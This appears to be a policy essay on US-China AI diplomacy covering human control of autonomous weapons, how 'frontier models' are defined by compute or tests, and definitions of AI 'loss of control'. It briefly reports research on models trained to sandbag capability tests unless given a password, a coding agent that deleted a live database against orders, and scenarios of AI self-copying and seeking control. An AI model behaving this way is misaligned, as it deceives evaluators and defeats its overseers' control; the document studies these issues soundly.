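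Some Chinese specialists want the two governments to agree on terminology before attempting anything larger. One of them, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and proposes narrower work, including a "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks". She also warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other.

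## What would count as human control over a weapon?

American and Chinese leaders have accepted that people should keep control of nuclear launches, and perhaps of AI weapons in general, but they have not explained what a person must do to be in control. Campaigners and diplomats have argued about this since 2013, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva. Four cases help to compare their answers:

- Target list: an AI system ranks suspected enemy fighters, and an officer approves each strike in a few seconds.
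- Search area: a commander sends drones to hunt for air-defence radars in a set area for two hours, and the drones pick which ones to attack.
- Automatic defence: a ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles.
- Nuclear warning: an AI system reports an attack, and a president relies on the report in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### The campaigners' test

The fullest answer came with the phrase "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the phrase to Article 36, a British organization that works to prevent harm from weapons. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. This person must act for the weapon to fire but contributes nothing to the decision.

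*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) says that real control would require technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and the setting. People must be able to act in time and to intervene, and someone must be accountable for the result. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* adds that control must cover individual attacks, so a general's approval of a bombing campaign is not enough to give control over each strike in it.

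All of these conditions come in degrees, and Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* concedes that they do not settle how much control is enough. The organization has also called "meaningful human control" a "placeholder". A briefing by Article 36 (2014) listed rival adjectives already in use, such as "appropriate" and "necessary", and correctly predicted that states would disagree over the nature and extent of control.

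In the phrase "meaningful human control", "meaningful" is vague and "control" is ambiguous. Control can mean being able to step in while a weapon operates, or knowing beforehand what the weapon will do. A gunner cannot call back an artillery shell but knows roughly where it will land. The operator of an erratic drone may be able to switch it off at any moment but not to predict what it will attack.

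### "Appropriate levels" in the American directive

The American military has had its own standard since 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Because this rule covers design, a targeting system that lets an officer study each target for ten minutes may comply even when headquarters allows ten seconds. A separate rule requires the people who use the weapon to take "appropriate care", which is no more precise.

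Other parts of the directive are firmer. They define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons outright.

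This standard may already be changing. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, orders an update to the directive on autonomy in weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the deadline as 90 days, with yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best evidence of American policy.

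Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) points out that the memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which will make it hard for outsiders to judge how the update changes the rules on human oversight. If the United States promised China "appropriate" human judgement, China would be relying on a standard that the Pentagon can revise every year and may keep partly secret.

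### China's five traits

China's approach is to describe the weapons that nobody should have. In a working paper of 2022 for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, with no human intervention or control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
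- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, settings and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China had used the same five in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. That year it also said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five traits to be "unacceptable", since the first alone would rule out every rifle. A manufacturer could then avoid the label by removing any one trait. A drone swarm that hunts people without supervision would not be "unacceptable" if it had an off switch, or if it had no off switch but ran on fixed software that never learned. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five traits, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The fourth trait alone would already make it unlawful,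 because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks.

The paper describes the list as "not limited to" these characteristics. This wording narrows the category, though it sounds as if it would widen it, because a weapon must have every trait on the list to qualify and each added trait rules out more weapons.

According to the same paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but are always under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. Many weapons would fail this test without having all five traits of an unacceptable weapon. One example is a missile that searches for its own target and cannot be recalled but does not learn. The paper does not specify what a state may do with such weapons, so China could condemn a rival's missile for failing the test for acceptable weapons and defend its own because it lacks one of the five traits.

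### The UN text

The UN talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The draft's main phrase for the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that in September 2025 delegates were still debating what the phrase meant.

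Meanwhile, the duty attached to the phrase grew weaker. The November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dropped the prohibition. Control was "needed" to ensure that states complied with international law, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. A human should assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. The weapon should be possible to deactivate in time "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so even a weapon that nobody could switch off might meet that condition.

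The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this leaves key questions open. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a sensor might count as part of a weapon just because it could feed data into an attack.

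The word order of the phrase about control changed too. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented the report. "Human" naturally applied to both nouns in the older order, but now it applies only to "judgment", so a determined lawyer could argue that a computer may supply the control. That would be a poor argument, but Sofaer also based much of his case on a small point of wording, the words after a comma.

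In den Bosch tried to remove some unclear language. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates the day before the report's adoption that he now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" has no clearer boundary than "substantial". He had also deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while others might have seen "should" as weakening states' existing duties.

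Governments also put their own readings on record. Türkiye told the United Nations meeting on 4 September that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later Russia called human control important, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Under Russia's reading, a state could hardly ever break a promise of human control, because it would decide what the promise required. Austria warned at the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. China welcomed the report in a short statement that did not mention control.

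In November the convention's parties met to decide what to do with the text. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a political declaration, so the parties have two years to draft rules but have not agreed on whether those rules will be binding.

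### The four cases under each standard

| Case | Article 36's elements | American directive | China's five traits | UN report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target list | Probably not control | Allowed if the level of judgement is "appropriate" | Not unacceptable | Outside the definition, unless the system can also fire unaided |
| Search area | Depends on the area, time and targets | Allowed after senior review | Not unacceptable if people can call the drones back | Covered, but allowed within limits |
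| Automatic defence | Depends on how predictable the gun and its surroundings are | Allowed, usually without senior review | Not unacceptable if the crew can switch it off | Covered if it can kill, but allowed within limits |
| Nuclear warning | Depends on time and independent information | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The officer with the target list is in a similar position to the person with the fire button, though a few seconds with a photograph gives the officer more to go on than a light would. Under the American directive, the system may not count as an autonomous weapon, because an operator chooses each target. In that case it would not need the special senior review. The UN definition can cover the system even though it seems to exclude cases where a human intervenes, because In den Bosch stressed that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. If the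 software is connected to weapons and could fire without the officer, the system is covered even while the officer is pressing the button. CSIS proposes to go further and treat the software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The statement that a commander set the area and time of a search can describe very different levels of control. It is true of drones that search a square of 20 kilometres by 20 for two hours. It is also true of drones that search a square ten times as wide for a week, which is 100 times the area for 84 times as long. The commander may know that the smaller square contains only desert and radars, but nobody could know what the drones will meet in the larger one. The UN measures include the right variables but set no figures for them.

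The kind of target also matters. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the experts had dropped a rule confining such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon reaches them, as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning carries civilians in the afternoon.

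The boundary of the UN definition is also vague here. In den Bosch distinguished a "specific group of targets" that the attackers choose themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. He stated only that the definition still covers the second case, which implies that it may not cover the first. A commander who wanted to avoid the definition could describe every vehicle in a province as one enemy formation.

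Governments justify automatic defence more readily than other uses of autonomous weapons. The American directive exempts supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, including by missiles. When a ship uses an automatic gun against missiles, nobody approves each shot, but the crew decides when to switch the gun on, and little else on the open sea flies towards a ship as fast as a missile. If the same gun stood next to a busy airport, the risk of hitting something else would be far greater, and the crew would have no more time to prevent it.

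The nuclear warning falls outside every standard for autonomous weapons because a warning system does not fire anything, but Article 36's elements still apply by analogy. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would hardly have used so few missiles and because ground radars showed nothing. He had a second source of information and an idea of how the first might fail. A president with ten minutes and a single AI assessment might have neither. The United States addressed this in its 2022 nuclear policy review by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it.

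The Lima sentence permits the nuclear warning case and does not apply to the other three. Xi's phrase at Shenzhen nominally covers all four cases but does not settle any of them. Under Bessent's wording, an officer who taps "approve" is involved, but it is disputable whether the commander who set the search area is "involved" in what the drones later attack.

### Approval without control

An officer can approve every strike on a computer-generated list and still have almost no influence on who dies, because people tend to follow a computer's suggestion even when better evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

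Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer that alerted them to most events, and half watched the same gauges without help. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students took it anyway about 65% of the time. Experience does not seem to prevent these errors. In an earlier simulator study by the same group, 25 professional pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report.

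Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to the target list. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to identify it as an enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. The robot's advice lowered their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%.

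Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 mistakes and officers behave like these participants. Judging alone, they would object to about 70 of the mistakes. If they dropped two thirds of these objections because the computer disagreed, they would stop about 23 mistaken strikes. The other 77 would go ahead with a human's approval on record.

But the participants were not soldiers, and they had no reason to know how unreliable the robot was. The bias also varies between people. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. Training may therefore help, though an officer with only a few seconds to decide has little chance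 to apply it.

Real cases are harder to interpret. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found several causes, probably including a fault in the jet's identification equipment. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence officers it interviewed had often spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that analysts check against other sources.

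The December 2025 UN draft recommended measures against automation bias, but only "as much as possible". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the mention and called the bias a threat to meaningful human control. Governments would also struggle to verify each other's compliance. A satellite can photograph a drone, but it cannot show how long an officer looked at a screen or how often that officer withheld approval. A state that reduced approval to a formality could truthfully report that a human had authorized every strike.

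### The case for a flexible standard

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, settings and even the functions of a single weapon. The ship's gun supports this argument. No single review time would suit both that gun and a strike on a house, because requiring a minute of human review before every shot would leave the ship defenceless, while a minute may be far too short to establish whether a family is inside the house.

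More direct human control does not always lead to better decisions. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. A rule that always favoured human judgement over the machine would not have saved the passengers.

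The law of war already uses flexible standards, such as the duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Russia and the United States argue that this law is enough and that autonomous weapons need no new binding rules, as bdnews24 (2026) reported from Geneva in March.

These are good reasons for a standard that varies with the weapon, but much weaker reasons for letting each state judge its own weapons, as Russia proposes. The UN draft's limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks would affect a ship's gun and a drone swarm differently, and governments could still argue about whether twelve hours is too long. But a state that sent out drones with no time limit would struggle to find a defensible reading of the draft that allowed it.

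## Which AI systems would a promise about "frontier models" cover?

A promise about AI also has to identify the systems it applies to. If the United States and China agreed to warn each other before releasing a dangerous model, they would probably use the term "frontier model", because lawmakers, researchers and journalists already do. Some of these people use it to mean a model among the most capable of its time. Others mean one trained with more than a set amount of computation, or one that has shown a particular ability in tests. A government that wanted to keep quiet about a new model could choose a definition that excluded it.

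### The most capable models of the day

The Bletchley Declaration, which both governments endorsed in November 2023, comes closest to a shared definition. It defines the "frontier" mainly as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the standard is roughly OpenAI's GPT-4, and the term now covers many models, some small enough to run on a laptop. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the term covers only the few best models at that time. The word "currently" in the ABM Treaty caused a similar dispute, though the negotiating record in that case gave a fairly clear answer.

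Most people who say "frontier" probably mean the moving standard. It is vague, since nobody has settled whether the frontier includes the best three models or the best thirty. Under this standard, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon drops out of the category once enough better models appear, even though it is no safer than before. A country whose companies trail by a year could claim to have no frontier models, and the promise would then bind only the other side. A company that kept its strongest model in-house could claim that the weaker one it was selling was no longer at the frontier. Other governments could not check this claim, because ranking models requires access to all of them.

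The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, seems to rely on this everyday sense. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the controls and audits it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Neither account includes a definition of the term or a threshold for it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House also announced no means of enforcement. Each company can therefore decide which of its own models qualify, at least until the signers produce the common standards they agreed to work on. That may do little harm among six companies that meet regularly,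 but the same wording in a promise between rival governments would let each side decide which of its models are covered.

Translation would add little to the problem. Beijing News, relaying a state television report on the accord, called the systems *qianyan moxing*, which literally means "frontier models" and is just as vague.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to define frontier models by training compute, which a developer can calculate. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure comes from a 2023 US executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law has a separate category for large developers, those with annual revenue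 above $500 million. A revenue test would work poorly in an international agreement because a government laboratory may have no revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A cost test must specify whose prices to use, and a model could fall below the threshold simply because chips had become cheaper. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York dropped the cost test and adopted California's definition in amendments its governor signed on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New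 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The European Union's AI Act does not use the term "frontier model". It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, but the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

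No Chinese law or national standard in force seems to set a compute threshold. The main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to "services" offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, whatever the model's size. Chinese documents more often refer to "large models", "foundation models" or "generative AI services" than to frontier models. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. In a 2024 draft AI law, some Chinese legal scholars suggested special duties for foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use, but left the government to choose the level.

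A Chinese official used to these rules might sincerely assume that a promise about models applied to products on the market, while an American official used to SB 53 might assume that it applied from training onward.

| Rule | What makes a model covered | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The developer, then the European Commission |
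| September 2026 accord | No known definition | In practice, each company |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | A service to the public in mainland China | The provider and the regulator |

### One model and two totals

Developers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

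Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

- Active parameters only: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- All parameters: 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

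The lower total is less than a third of the EU threshold and the higher one is about nine times it, so whether Kimi K2 exceeds the threshold depends only on the counting rule.

The lower total is the better answer under the EU's AI Act, which counts the computation used in training, because the chips did almost no arithmetic with the idle parameters. But if a treaty gave only the formula and didn't specify which parameters to count, both totals would be defensible. Each government could then count only active parameters for its own models and all parameters for the other side's.

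### What else belongs in the total

Most developers now follow the initial training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. SB 53 counts the compute used in this stage. An agreement that referred only to "training compute" would let a party argue that only the initial training counts. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as the initial training. A model that used 6 × 10^25 operations in each stage would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 only if both stages counted.

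Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal even when it adds little to the total compute used in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its base model into R1, a model that reasons at length, had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base. R1 solved about 80% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics contest, while DeepSeek's earlier chat model, built on the same base, had solved 39%.

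Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, causes more trouble. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train a model with only seven billion parameters. That model solved 56% of the same contest problems, against 9% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's widely used general model at the time. Someone has to decide whether the stronger model's compute counts toward the smaller one's total. If it does, a company that trains on a rival's outputs may be unable to calculate the total, because the rival's compute is usually secret.

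New York's original text also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It still would not have covered DeepSeek's small model, both because R1, the model it was distilled from, was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and because the distillation almost certainly cost much less than $5 million. The California definition that New York later adopted does not mention distillation.

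When one company fine-tunes another's model, it can be unclear whether it has made a new model. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. European Commission guidelines from 2025 use a proportion instead, and generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if its changes took more than a third of the original compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, changes that took just over 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's minimum, could make the company the provider of a new model.

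None of these thresholds includes the computation used to run a model after training, although a model often does better when it can work on a problem for longer. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computation to solve them, with the same training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the trend toward using more computation to run models weakens any rule based on training alone. A state could keep a model below the training threshold and then run it on a very large number of chips.

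Unreleased and military models matter most between rivals, and national laws treat them very unevenly. SB 53 applies once a developer begins training a model on which it "intends to use" enough computing power, even if the model is never released. The word "intends" creates the same problem as other purpose tests, since a developer could claim that it had planned a smaller run. The main European duties apply only when a developer puts a model on the market, and the EU exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Chinese rules exempt organizations that do not offer their technology to the public. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the risks that developers must manage, so it does little about military use of a covered model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the United States and China borrowed from these laws without addressing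 the exemptions, either could call its most dangerous model a military project and exclude it from the promise.

### Does compute measure what matters?

A compute threshold is only useful if it picks out the models that people worry about, and it does this less reliably over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when California passed its law would take about an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, in September 2027, and a developer could train a model with that capability while staying well below the threshold.

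A model trained with less compute can be better than one trained with more, even when both come out in the same year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, although GPT-5 was stronger on most tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning.

Getting under a threshold may, however, be harder than the eight-month figure suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the efficiency gains by testing individual innovations. They reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the gains they could explain grew with the size of the model, and that small models had progressed much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Even if they are right, distilling a large model remains a way to get under the threshold.

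A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as spending grows. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also considered a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But that works only if governments know the size of the largest run, which could be secret.

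Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, but they can't test a model until it exists. Lawmakers can also revise the threshold, although California's legislators made this harder when they removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53.

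Compute is measurable, as the defenders say, but a developer can measure it much more easily than a foreign government can. Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese company ran 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalents, for 100 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the total was about 10^26 operations. At 30% it was 7.5 × 10^25, and at 50% it was 1.25 × 10^26. American intelligence could therefore know the number of chips and the dates and still be unable to tell whether the model had passed the American threshold of 10^26. The five percent rule for missiles in SALT II had the same weakness.

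Smaller training runs are even harder to spot. On the same assumptions, about 900 chips could have trained Kimi K2 in 100 days. MIRI, an American institute that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, includes a draft treaty in its *Summary* (2026). The difficulty of spotting small runs helps explain why the treaty also covers hardware, starting at clusters equivalent to only 16 H100 chips. Such a cluster would need about fifty years to reach the EU line. The low limit makes it harder to hide a large run in many small buildings, but it would require inspectors in a very large number of places.

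A clear numerical threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it, as banks did with their 364-day guarantees. A government could then truthfully report that a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations was not a frontier model, and critics could fault only the choice of threshold.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Trump administration has taken a different approach from California's. Its executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates the category of a "covered frontier model" based on how well a model performs in tests of advanced cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under this entirely voluntary arrangement, developers may ask about a model while they are still building it, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted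 partners receive it.

Defining frontier models by their performance on capability tests comes closer to what governments fear. If a small distilled model could break into a power company, a cyber test might catch it even though a compute threshold would not. But the definition would miss dangers that the tests don't measure. If they covered only hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a virus would fall outside the definition.

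Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the hundredth, or with better software tools, so a model that scores low may still have the ability. A developer can also hide an ability. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could train language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password. The NSA may have enough cooperation from American companies to guard against this, but it could expect much less from a Chinese laboratory.

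The order classifies the testing process, and in August the White House said it would not publish the framework for vetting models, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from smaller American developers. Some secrecy is reasonable because published tests could show attackers which abilities are within reach and let developers train models specifically to pass. But China could not rely on a promise about "covered frontier models" without knowing the tests or their thresholds. The United States would have the same difficulty with a secret Chinese test.

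To test each other's models directly, each country would have to give a rival access to some of its most valuable technology, and perhaps reveal which weaknesses its intelligence services were looking for. The two governments could more easily agree on a compute threshold and have each developer run a shared set of tests on every model above it. They would still need to agree on how to count compute. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Kimi K2 would not be tested if the two sides counted only active parameters, even if it would have scored highly.

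## When has control of an AI system been lost?

Even if the United States and China agreed on which models to cover, a promise to warn each other of trouble would need to specify which events require a warning. "Loss of control" is an obvious candidate, because officials and researchers in both countries worry about it. But some definitions apply as soon as a model ignores an instruction, while others apply only when nobody has a clear way to stop the model.

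### Definitions in English

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries, takes the stricter view. Its 2025 definition covers systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, 2025). The 2026 edition also refers to systems outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Computer Weekly reported that this edition found that existing systems could not yet bring this about.

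The European Union sets a lower threshold for loss of control in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this is one of the four risks that companies must always assess.

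Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research illustrate the difference with a coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Regaining control was simple, so the event falls outside the international definition. It arguably meets the EU's definition because the user could not "reliably direct" the system, but "reliably" is vague. A model that obeys 999 of every 1,000 instructions may sound reliable even though it disobeys 10,000 a day if it receives ten million.

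A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 lists seven kinds of behaviour, any of which counts as loss of control, including operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". A chatbot that its operator intended to discuss only taxes would qualify if it gave out a soup recipe. Only the last item mentions harm, covering a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A lawyer could argue from the word "otherwise" that the first six count only if they are harmful too.

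California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define "loss of control."

The definitions also differ on whether the AI system or its supervisors must be at fault. Suppose an engineer deletes the only password that can shut down a trading program, and the program keeps trading as instructed. The EU definition fits this case because people can no longer shut the program down, but the Senate bill's definition fits poorly because the program is still following its instructions. A definition from RAND, an American research institute, starts from a failure of "human oversight", which could include a supervisor who approves whatever the computer suggests.

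The EU Code also differs from the international definition in referring to "a model" rather than "one or more" systems. If thousands of trading programs from different firms crash a market while each follows its owner's orders, people can still direct every program, but nobody controls the result. The EU wording would probably not cover this case, and the international wording would cover it only if the programs counted as a group.

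| Definition | Can people regain control? | Is harm necessary? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No clear path | No | One or more systems operate outside anyone's control |
| EU Code | Possibly | No | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Senate bill | Possibly | Clearly for only one of seven behaviours | A system departs from its instructions, rules or intended scope |
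| RAND | Not specified | Consequences must be unintended and "potentially catastrophic" | People fail to constrain a system |
| SB 53 reporting duty | Not specified | Death or bodily injury | Not specified |

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term "loss of control" with three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They set the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, but they do not present any of their boundaries as exact.

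The evidence behind these degrees is thin. The researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and could estimate the cost of only 12. They wanted to rate how severe each scenario was and how hard it would be to interrupt, but used the same cost estimate for both. A dollar threshold would also work badly for an alert system, because a warning would help most in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows what it will cost.

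### The Chinese term

The usual Chinese term is *shikong* (失控), literally "lose control". Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car, a lost temper or an escalating war. For example, China's 2023 position paper on Ukraine used it in calling on all parties to keep the crisis from "spiraling out of control" (official English version).

China's main official text on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from a national standards body. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets it as showing growing concern about loss of control over AI. The framework does not seem to give a one-sentence definition of loss of control, but it includes the possibility that an AI system will suddenly become more intelligent, gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. This scenario is close to the international definition and very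 different from a case in which a coding system deletes a database.

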